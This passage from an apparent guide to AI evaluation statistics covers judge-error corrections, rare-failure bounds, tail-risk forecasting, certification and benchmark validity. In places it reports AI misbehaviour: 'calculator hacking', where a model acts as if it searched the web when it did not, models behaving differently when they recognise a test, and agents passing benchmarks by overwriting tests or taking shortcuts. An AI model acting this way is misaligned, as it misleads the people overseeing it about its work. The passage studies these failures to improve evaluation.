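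Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction for this reason. It assumes that the judge's error rates on good and bad answers are the same in use as in the calibration set. It also gives a wider interval, which an evaluator with a fresh random sample has little reason to accept. But an evaluator who has to reuse an old calibration set may have no better option, provided those error rates have stayed the same.

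When human labels are scarce, evaluators can also limit the estimates of d and a to plausible values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and both error rates together, but keeps each error rate within a range calculated from the human labels. The range narrows as labels are added. This biases the estimate somewhat if the true error rate lies outside the range, but makes the estimate vary less. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. The reduction was up to about 30% when the researchers grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated separate error rates for each group.

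### A limit on the savings

A judge's value depends on the correlation, ρ, between its verdicts and the reference standard. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can make each human label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, however many outputs it grades. In the example with a d of 0.7 and an a of 0.1, ρ² is 0.375, so 200 human labels are worth at most 320.

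They then consider a judge that agrees with the reference standard no more often than the model it grades is correct. For such a judge, ρ² can't exceed one half, so it can at best double the value of the human labels. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passed everything would agree with the reference standard 90% of the time but provide no information. A judge that catches 80% of the model's failures and wrongly flags 10% of its correct answers is much more useful, but its agreement rate is only 89%. With this judge, each human label is worth at most about 1.45 labels used without a judge.

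This is common when evaluators test a new model that is better than any available judge. The proof also assumes that people choose the outputs to label at random, that the judge agrees with the reference standard at least half the time, that its verdict is pass or fail, and that the estimate has to be right on average. Dorner and colleagues found the same limit for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict.

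The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the maximum rises from two to four. The data-analysis judge described earlier had a reference answer for every request and agreed with people 93% of the time, while the agents it graded succeeded on about 40% of requests. At the error rates found in its audit, each human label could be worth about four labels used without the judge.

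Dorner and colleagues also calculated how much judge models could at most reduce the number of labels needed to evaluate real models on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, judges giving pass-or-fail verdicts could cut the number by at least half only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In most cases the reduction was well below half, even when the judge was better than the model it graded. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts sometimes came close to halving the number but never did.

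### Comparing two systems with one calibration set

A judge with a high agreement rate can still rank systems in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues describe a judge that marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Model A answers those 80 correctly and five of the others, while model B answers the same 80 and ten of the others. A's true score is 85 and B's is 90. But on the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it gives marks only for wrong answers, so it scores A at 95 and B at 90.

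A judge that agrees with the reference standard 90% of the time could overstate one model's score by 10 points and understate another's by 10. Without further information, its raw scores would reliably rank two models only if those scores differed by more than 20 points.

Correcting the scores solves this problem if evaluators measure d and a separately for each model. That requires labels for every model, so it is tempting to measure the rates once and reuse them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose a judge gives models A and B raw pass rates of p₁ and p₂. If evaluators correct both with the same d and a, the estimated difference between the models is:

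(p₂ − p₁) / (d − a)

The corrected difference is the raw difference divided by d − a. As long as d is greater than a, the correction can't change which model is ahead. If the raw scores rank the models in the wrong order, the correction makes the wrong model's lead look larger.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the calibration set. In biology, Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, so Gemma 3's true lead was 4.8 points. The table shows the lead each method estimated, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

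| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration sets | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The judges were much less reliable on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's. Mistral Large wrongly flagged about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only about 1% of Qwen's, and its d − a was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen. The raw scores therefore put Qwen ahead by about 13 points, and dividing this false lead by 0.38 increased it to 33. With separate error rates for the two models, the Rogan–Gladen interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but exaggerated Gemma 3's lead,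 and with Mistral Large as the judge, its interval missed the true value. Fiedler used a single split of the questions, so an unrepresentative calibration set may explain part of the exaggeration.

An evaluator who had measured d − a separately for each model would have had a clear warning in biology but a weaker one in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference in d − a included zero for both judges. Gemma 3 was ahead in mathematics by only 0.3 points, but correcting with Qwen's error rates put it behind by 8.9 points under one judge and 5.7 under the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ put it behind by less than a point, with intervals that included the true value. When two models are this close, a small difference in how the judge treats them can change which one appears better.

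Raw scores can also give the right difference by luck. On law questions, the two models answered 33.4% and 30.8% correctly, but Mistral Large scored them at 72.3% and 69.8%. Both scores were about 39 points too high, so the difference between them was still nearly exact.

Fiedler recommends measuring d − a for each model before sharing a calibration set. This uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save, but evaluators may be able to reuse the rates in later tests once they have shown that a judge treats a group of models alike. If the rates differ, Fiedler advises evaluators to weaken their claims rather than look for the method that gives the most favourable answer.

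### When the reference standard is wrong

Fiedler counted an answer as correct if it matched the exam's answer key, but asked the judges whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient. If a model chose the right letter for a bad reason, a judge following its instructions would flag the answer, and the comparison would count this as a false alarm. Some of Mistral Large's apparent errors in judging Gemma 3's answers may be of this kind.

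Other reference standards are themselves proxies. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) compared LLM judges with quality labels for 54 directories of code. Human experts had scored only 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated on their scores had labelled the other 39, so the reported agreement is mostly between models. The paper acknowledges this as a weakness.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, which can badly distort a check's measured error rates when failures are rare. Suppose the judge catches 80% of bad answers, and the pharmacists misjudge 5% of answers at random. If 100 of 1,000 answers are bad, the pharmacists correctly mark 95 of them as bad, but they also mark 45 of the 900 good answers as bad. The judge flags 76 of those 95 bad answers and only about 2 of the 45 good ones, so it appears to catch 78 of 140 bad answers, or 56%.

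If the reviewers make the same mistakes as the judge, the judge will look more accurate than it is. For example, pharmacists who used the same outdated dose limit as the judge would also pass the 20 bad answers it missed, so its detection rate would appear to be 100%.

None of the corrections can detect either problem. They estimate the pass rate these reviewers would give if they graded everything, which in the first case is 86% instead of the true 90%. More labels from the same reviewers would only narrow the interval around 86%.

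#### How many reviewers should grade each output?

Evaluators can roughly estimate how often graders make mistakes by having two people grade the same outputs independently. If two equally careful pharmacists disagree on 10% of answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, each is wrong about 5% of the time. Mistakes they share won't show up as disagreements. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of changes that the projects had already accepted, which shows how much two rounds of expert review can differ.

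Evaluators with a fixed budget have to choose between reviewing more outputs and assigning more reviewers to each. Suppose the pharmacy can afford 600 reviews, each reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, and 90% of the answers are good. With one reviewer for each of 600 answers, the estimate is 86% on average, plus or minus 2.8 points, a range that excludes the true rate of 90%. With three reviewers for each of 200 answers and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong verdict falls to about 0.7% if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. The estimate is about 89.4% on average, plus or minus 4.3 points. The second design gives a wider interval, but its estimate is usually closer to the true rate.

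#### When no single answer is correct

Reviewers sometimes disagree because they are judging questions with no single right answer, such as whether an explanation is brief enough or which of two poems is better. Lee and colleagues' method assumes that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. A majority vote is one such rule, but it discards the minority's view, so an answer that 51% of customers find clear would count the same as one that all of them find clear.

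Evaluators can still estimate the share of people who would accept an output, averaged over all outputs. One randomly chosen reviewer per output is enough for this, and adding outputs is a better use of the budget than adding reviewers. Chatbot Arena's win rates are averages of this kind. In Chen and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 4 won 49.6% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so voters were almost evenly divided overall.

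An average pass rate doesn't show whether people disagree about individual outputs. If 60% of verdicts are passes, everyone may accept the same 60% of outputs, or each output may appeal to 60% of people. Having two people review each output can distinguish these cases, because they would always agree in the first and agree only 52% of the time in the second. In the second case, even the best possible judge would match a randomly chosen person's verdict only 60% of the time.

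Evaluators can also calculate separate pass rates for groups with different standards, such as pharmacists and patients. If they need one overall result, they can count the disputed outputs first as passes and then as failures, and report the range. An example is the 11% to 31% given earlier for the share of changes that were wrong among those that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

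## How many rare failures can remain after a clean result?

An AI system can pass a test of 1,000 outputs without a single failure found and still fail about 3,000 times in every million uses, or more if the check is imperfect. Suppose the pharmacy's staff pick 1,000 answers at random from real use, and pharmacists read them all and find nothing wrong. If the assistant fails on a share f of questions, the chance of getting 1,000 good answers is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when f is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million, and it is smaller at any higher failure rate.

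According to the rule of three, when n independent, representative trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If an AI assistant gives 1,000 good answers in such a test, the upper limit is still about 3,000 failures per million answers. Its actual failure rate may be lower, or even zero.

A low limit on the failure rate therefore requires a very large test. The staff would need 300,000 clean answers to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 100,000, and three billion to show that they are rarer than one in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible in this range. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, so a forecast of incidents also depends on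 what evaluators count as a failure, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out.

### When the check misses some failures

Now suppose the model judge reads the 1,000 answers, the pharmacists review only those it flags, and every flag turns out to be a false alarm. If the judge's detection rate, d, is 80%, it finds failures at a rate of f × d. The rule of three limits that rate to 3/n, so the limit on f is 3/(nd), or about 3,750 per million.

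The staff also have to estimate d. If they tried the judge on 20 known bad answers and it caught 16, the 95% interval for d extends down to about 56%. Using this lower limit raises the bound to roughly 5,300 per million. Combining the two limits is approximate because either could be wrong. A stricter calculation that keeps the total risk of error at 5% gives about 6,500 per million.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The rule of three would give a limit of about 4 per million. But the researchers assumed only that their automated audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This raised the limit for each kind to about 29 per million, which would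 allow about 29,000 cases in a billion conversations.

Even this limit holds only if the audit never misses a kind of misbehaviour that appears ten times. The evidence for that is a single earlier case, in which an audit of simulated conversations with GPT-5.1 would have found "calculator hacking". The model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. One success in one attempt is compatible with a detection rate as low as 5%, and Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited.

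### Looking for misses among the passes

Evaluators can look for missed failures by reviewing outputs that the check didn't flag, but most of the outputs they review will be sound. If 1% of 100,000 outputs are failures, a check that detects 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of sound outputs will flag 800 of the 1,000 failures and 1,980 of the 99,000 sound outputs. The other 97,220 outputs will include only 200 failures.

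A reviewer finds a failure about once in every 3.5 flagged outputs, but only once in every 486 unflagged ones on average. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed failure, the reviewer needs to read about 1,450 random unflagged outputs. If that sample contains only one, the total number of missed failures could be anywhere from 2 to about 370. Estimating the total to within about 20% would require reading around 31,000 unflagged outputs, nearly a third of them.

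If the check also gives a suspicion score, reviewers can concentrate on outputs that it almost flagged. Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged outputs have high scores and contain 150 of the 200 misses. A reviewer reads 1,000 of these and 450 of the other 92,220. The high-scoring sample should contain about 30 misses. Since the reviewer read one in five of the high-scoring outputs, multiplying by five gives an estimate of about 150 misses in that group.

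The low-scoring sample will probably contain no misses, but by the rule of three, the group it came from could still have up to about 610. Finding one miss in the sample would add 205 to the estimate. Reviewing suspicious cases is therefore a good way to find examples of failures, but it doesn't help rule out failures that the check scores low. The weights correct for uneven sampling only if the sample includes cases from every group.

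### Making harmful answers more common

The same kind of correction works when evaluators alter the model itself. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular request. They steer the model towards harmful answers, collect answers from the steered version, and weight each harmful answer by p/q, where p is the probability that the original model would write it and q is the probability that the steered version would.

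For example, suppose 5 of 500 steered answers are harmful, and each is 100 times as likely from the steered model as from the original. Each counts as one hundredth of an answer, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. In the researchers' tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to match its results. It requires access to the model's internal activity, and the steered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. Blending the two models' word probabilities can ensure this.

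Their results also show that testing one answer per request can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when the researchers sampled one answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. A model judge graded these answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer on 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The judge can't make mistakes that often on every model's answers, because it found a harmful answer on only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. But some of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B may still be false alarms.

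*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains that searching for prompts that make a model fail shows where and how it fails, but not how probable those failures are among ordinary prompts.

### Planting known failures

Evaluators can estimate d without waiting for real failures by planting known ones. The pharmacy's staff might write 100 bad answers, mix them with ordinary ones, and count how many of the bad ones the judge flags. If it flags 80, the 95% interval for d is about 71% to 87%. The bound for 1,000 clean answers is then about 4,200 failures per million, compared with 5,300 when the staff had only 20 known failures.

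This works only if planted failures are as hard to detect as real ones. Invented mistakes tend to be easy to recognise, such as a dose ten times too high. If the judge catches 95% of those but only 40% of the assistant's real mistakes, the staff will calculate a bound of about 3,200 per million when it should be 7,500. Planting more failures of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Real failures from complaints or earlier versions of the assistant are usually better to plant, though complaints mostly come from customers who noticed something wrong.

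### Forecasting from a small test

Evaluators can also learn something from how close a model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a request can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if the model refuses it in a test. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability, p, and use it to forecast the riskiest request in a much larger deployment:

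1. They measure p for each test request, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer.
2. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of requests that score at least ψ. In this formula, a is the slope of the line, not the false-alarm rate.
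4. They extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the forecast for the riskiest of n requests: ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose that one request in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 requests would probably find nothing. But if the trend holds for rarer requests, one in 10,000 has at least a 4.6% chance, and one in 100,000 has at least a 13% chance.

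Jones and colleagues mainly tested forecasts of how likely a model was to produce specific harmful outputs about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast this probability for the riskiest request in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

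The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and the test and deployment requests came from the same source. Real users may find new uses for a model, and attackers change their requests when the old ones fail.

#### A later test on real prompts

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. It measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 prompts in the test set, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for each of the 11 models. At each model's worst size, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

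Rare kinds of prompt can cause errors like these. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that the model handles badly. A test of 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including one, while a deployment of 100,000 will include about ten. If the test misses the trick, the line is fitted only to ordinary prompts, and extending it doesn't predict failures on the trick. More careful curve-fitting can't fix this if the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts carries no information about its behaviour on the rare ones.

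These underestimates come from test sets smaller than any in Jones and colleagues' main comparison, and the factors of 5 to 246 are for each model's least favourable deployment size. The method can also overestimate risk. In another analysis, Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts to forecast the highest score among 50,000, and the forecasts were too high on average for four of five scores. Because the errors can go in either direction, a developer can't rely on them to provide a safety margin.

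Schwarzer and Niekum also trained models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. In their first runs on WildChat, the forecasts became more accurate, but the models' ordinary replies broke down, mostly into asterisks. The safeguard meant to preserve normal behaviour had measured the wrong part of the output. After the researchers fixed the safeguard and limited how far training could change the model, the squared forecast error fell to about a third, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

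### Certifying that the failure rate is below a limit

Often a company needs to know only whether the failure rate is below some limit, L. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, published a procedure for this in January 2026. It uses a large set of outputs that only a judge has graded, and a small calibration set that people have graded too:

1. The evaluators choose L and the risk they will accept of certifying a system that doesn't meet it, usually 5%.
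2. They use the calibration set to estimate the judge's detection rate, d, and false-alarm rate, a.
3. They calculate the share of outputs that the judge would flag if the system were exactly at the limit: L′ = a + (d − a)L.
4. They subtract a margin for chance and for uncertainty about d and a.
5. They certify the system if the judge flags a smaller share of the large set than the resulting threshold, c.

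With a 5% risk, the threshold is:

c = L′ − 1.645 √[L′(1 − L′)/n + L²d(1 − d)/m₀ + (1 − L)²a(1 − a)/m₁]

As before, n is the number of outputs that only the judge grades, and the calibration set has m₀ failing outputs and m₁ sound ones. A smaller calibration set makes the margin larger and the system harder to certify.

Suppose the pharmacy wants to certify a failure rate below 10%. Pharmacists grade 500 answers and find 25 bad ones, and the judge grades another 10,000. If d is 80% and a is 5%, L′ is 12.5% and the threshold is about 10.4%. Corrected for the judge's errors, a flag rate of 10.4% corresponds to a failure rate of 7.3%, so the assistant's estimated failure rate has to be well below the 10% limit to pass. The table compares this with other ways of testing the same assistant.

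| Evidence | Estimated failure rate needed to certify "below 10%" |
|---|---|
| Pharmacists' 500 verdicts alone | Below 7.8% |
| With the judge (d = 80%, a = 5%) | Below 7.3% |
| With a better judge (d = 95%, a = 1%) | Below 8.8% |
| With the original judge, if d and a were known exactly | Below 9.3% |

Certification is slightly harder with the pharmacy's judge than with the pharmacists' verdicts alone. Feng and colleagues derive how accurate a judge must be to be worth using, and this one is not accurate enough. They call the loss from having to estimate d and a the "oracle gap", which here is the difference between 7.3% and 9.3%.

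Feng and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data, on small models that classify toxic comments, and on a chatbot's answers from a safety dataset. It kept the risk of wrongful certification at about 5%. It certified more of the qualifying systems than a test using human labels alone when the judge was accurate, but fewer when the judge was poor. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than the procedure, although no practical method matched a test that used the judge's exact error rates.

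The paper describes its guarantee as valid for finite samples, but the theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. The approximation is weakest when failures are rare or the calibration set is tiny. For instance, if the set contains three failures and the judge catches them all, the formula treats d as exactly 100%. Evaluators also have to choose the judge using separate data, because picking the one that does best on the calibration set would make its error rates look too low.

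#### Why rare failures need a different approach

The main simulation certified failure rates below 25%, which is far above the limits that matter for dangerous failures. Suppose the pharmacy's limit is 0.1%. Its judge would flag 5.075% of answers from an assistant that fails at exactly that rate, and 5% from one that never fails. To tell these two apart, the staff would need an extremely precise estimate of a. They would need about 230,000 sound answers in the calibration set to have a 50% chance of certifying a flawless assistant. If pharmacists read the assistant's answers themselves, 3,000 answers with no failures would be enough.

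The judge becomes useful again if pharmacists review every answer it flags, because its false alarms are then no longer counted as failures. If d is 80%, about 3,750 answers without a confirmed failure would establish the limit, and the pharmacists would have to read only about 190 of them. The staff would still need good evidence that d is 80%.

### What no calculation repairs

All these limits assume that the trials represent real use. Williams and colleagues took real users' conversations with an earlier model and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Before they saw any data from GPT-5.4's real use, they predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. They then measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so a larger simulation with the same differences would have made the prediction more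 precise without correcting that error. A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes its answers unrepresentative even when the questions are real.

Dependent trials make a test look larger than it is. If the pharmacy's 1,000 test questions are 20 rewordings each of 50 originals, and the assistant gets either every version of a question right or every version wrong, the staff have only 50 independent trials. The upper limit is then about 6%, or 60,000 per million, instead of 3,000 per million. Failures can also cluster in use. Of a million answers, an assistant might give 3,000 bad ones spread over a year, or all 3,000 in one afternoon after a faulty update. The average rate is the same, but the staff are much more likely to notice the problem early if the failures are spread out.

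The calibration set also has to contain the kinds of failure that occur in use. If all the known bad answers involve wrong doses, the judge's 80% detection rate applies only to wrong doses. Its detection rate for dangerous combinations of medicines might be zero, in which case 3/(nd) gives no limit, however many answers the judge passes. Pharmacists who read a random sample of unflagged answers could find such failures without anticipating them, provided they can recognise a dangerous combination.

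## What must be shown before a proxy can replace direct testing?

Before a proxy can replace direct testing, evaluators need evidence for every step from the proxy's score to their decision. Suppose an airline wants an AI agent to handle refunds because the agent scored 85% on a benchmark with simulated customers. The airline is relying on five claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
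| The tasks represent the intended use | A comparison of the test's requests with a random sample of real ones |
| Success on the tasks reflects the target | Results for the same agents on the test and with real customers |
| The check detects the failures that matter | Detection and false-alarm rates from answers that people have also graded |
| The results carry over to this system and this use | Tests of the version, software and settings that the airline will run |
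| The evidence is still current | Regular human review, and new tests after any important change |

One false claim can make the score misleading, even if the evidence for the others is strong. If each of the five claims had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the rest, there would be only a 59% chance that all of them were true.

### How much evidence a claim needs

The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, from a construct, which they can't. Accuracy on questions from a particular algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. If an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the claim that it can also answer the textbook questions needs fairly little extra evidence, because both draw on similar techniques.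 Anyone who doubts the claim can test the system on the textbook questions. The claim that the system reasons as well as a human expert needs much more evidence, because expert reasoning also involves common sense and the ability to adapt.

Besides content validity, the coverage of relevant cases, they ask for four kinds of evidence:

- Criterion validity: the score agrees with, or predicts, a result that people already trust.
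- Construct validity: the test measures the whole ability and nothing else, so its scores should track other tests of the same ability and differ from tests of other abilities.
- External validity: the result holds in other settings.
- Consequential validity: using the test has acceptable effects. A popular mathematics benchmark could, for example, lead developers to neglect other kinds of reasoning.

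The airline can observe directly whether customers get the right refund, so it mainly needs criterion validity and doesn't have to settle whether the agent "reasons".

Salaudeen and colleagues also argue that a test too weak to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. A score of 85% might show that the agent knows the refund rules, even if it is little evidence of how the agent copes with an angry customer. But people may still use the score to support the broad claim. The EU's AI Act, for instance, refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. If those benchmarks don't capture the risk, the classification could create a false sense of security.

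### What published benchmarks provide

Most published benchmarks provide only part of this evidence. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, drawn from 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189 articles, and GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts read those, kept 445, and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, how its designers chose and scored its tasks, and what they claimed.

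| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chooses at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) are contested, including that of "harmlessness". The most worrying finding for anyone who wants to replace direct testing is that only 31.2% of designers offered any comparison with realistic conditions.

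These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 articles, their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52. GPT-4o mini had an F1 score of 84% in a trial of 50 articles, so it may well have discarded some eligible benchmarks. The review also leaves out companies' private tests and anything published since 2024.

Its eight recommendations include defining the ability precisely, testing other skills separately, and choosing tasks that represent the whole range. Other skills need separate tests because a model may know an answer but fail when the benchmark requires a complicated format. Reused material needs particular care. The AIME, an American mathematics exam, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on it and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

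A small random sample can be better evidence than a large collection of whatever was easy to find. The airline could draw 500 requests at random from last year's messages, which would include misspellings, half-finished questions and complaints about three things at once. Evaluators can also use such a sample to estimate how well a model would do on similar questions outside the test. In its report AI 800-3, NIST demonstrated statistical models for this purpose on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

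### Valid tasks and valid outcomes

A good set of tasks can still give a misleading score. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, separate two conditions that a test of an AI agent must meet. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. A task with a shortcut to the answer fails this condition. Outcome validity means that the check passes an attempt if and only if the agent has completed the task. A test suite that accepts faulty code lacks outcome validity.

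The researchers turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. The table shows some of the errors they measured.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success when a request is impossible | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
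| SWE-Lancer, programming jobs | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without doing any of the jobs |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena, tasks on websites | The check ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
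| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Websites have changed since the benchmark's release | A leading agent's score 28 points too low |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining code that an AI system had written, whereas the 38% and 100% are scores that an agent could get with no ability. A capable agent's score on the airline tasks isn't necessarily 38 points too high. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%, slightly less than one that did nothing.

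The OSWorld figure is probably a maximum. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%), so repairing them would add 28 points only if the agent then solved all 13.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in websites. In one type of attack, the attacker makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right. The benchmark checked the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by including the command anywhere, even if it never ran. This flaw had inflated scores by 32.5 points. In trial runs, agents also passed another test suspiciously often. The test required them to make the website contact a forbidden server, but they could pass by contacting the server themselves. Success rates fell by 10 points once the researchers prevented this.

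### Cheap trials of a check

Evaluators can find many faults of this kind by running cases whose correct result they already know.

| Control case | Expected result | What a surprise may mean |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | Fails | Agents can score points without the ability |
| An agent that returns everything it can find | Fails | The check looks for the right answer and ignores the rest |
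| Deliberately wrong answers | Flagged | The check misses obvious failures |
| Known-good work | Passes | The check rejects sound work, or the task is impossible |

In τ-bench, an agent that never replies can pass a task where it should refuse to change a ticket, because the database stays unchanged either way. A better check would also require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer why it can't be changed. An agent that copies out the whole database would pass another 2% of airline tasks, because the check for those tasks only requires matching text.

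Zhu and colleagues recommend producing known-good work with an oracle solver, a program that carries out the correct solution to each task. If the oracle solver fails a task, an agent's failure on that task is not evidence about the agent. METR used 47 human-written code changes similarly, to measure how often maintainers reject work that their projects had already accepted.

These trials are more useful for exposing a bad check than for confirming a good one, because deliberate mistakes may be much easier to detect than an agent's own. But evaluators who skip the trials may spend weeks collecting human grades for a check that an empty reply can pass.

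### Can a similar system stand in for a dangerous one?

A test may also have to use a different machine. An engineer can't responsibly find out whether an autonomous vehicle stops for pedestrians by sending people into the road. Laplante and colleagues proposed in 2024 that engineers test a less dangerous system and apply the results to the critical one. Their process has five phases:

1. Engineers assess whether the system is critical, meaning that its failure could cause the public substantial harm.
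2. They look for similar systems, comparing each on five dimensions: physical environment, purpose, operational characteristics, algorithms and development techniques. The operational characteristics include whether the system moves, what its mission is, and how serious its failures could be.
3. They run ordinary use cases on the proxies and the critical system to verify that they behave alike.
4. They write misuse cases for each proxy, describing what could go wrong, and rank them by risk. For a robot that kills weeds, a failed camera might cause it to spray a person.
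5. They run the misuse cases on the proxies.

In the worked example, a robot vacuum is one of the proxies for testing how a vehicle avoids obstacles. The vacuum's entries match the vehicle's in every category except social consequences, where the vehicle scores 9 out of 9 and the vacuum scores 0. Both machines score 9 for risk to people, and both have "target attack" among their missions. Entries like these make the match weak evidence that the two machines would fail in the same way.

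The categories also omit differences that greatly affect obstacle avoidance, such as speed and braking distance. Suppose both machines detect an obstacle half a second late. A vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second travels another 15 centimetres and bumps into a chair leg, while a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels another 7 metres. Engineers might not record the vacuum's delay as a failure.

If the vacuum and the vehicle share code, a fault in one may well exist in the other, so a failure in the vacuum is a good reason to inspect the vehicle. But if the vacuum passes its tests, that is very weak evidence that the vehicle is safe.

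The third phase is the most valuable because it includes the vehicle itself, but engineers can make that comparison only in situations that are safe enough to run. To learn whether the proxy and the vehicle share dangerous failures, they could use the proxy to predict what the vehicle will do in a somewhat riskier situation, then test the prediction on a closed track with dummies. A series of correct predictions would give them some reason to trust the next one. Laplante and colleagues report no trial of their process. They concede that a proxy is unlikely to cover every feature of the critical system and that equivalent training data may be impossible to obtain.

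### The same model in a different use

Results may not carry over even when the model stays the same. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that companies hosting the same model may run it with different input length limits or in a less capable, compressed form. It advises evaluators to record the model's version, provider and settings, and to investigate large differences from other published results.

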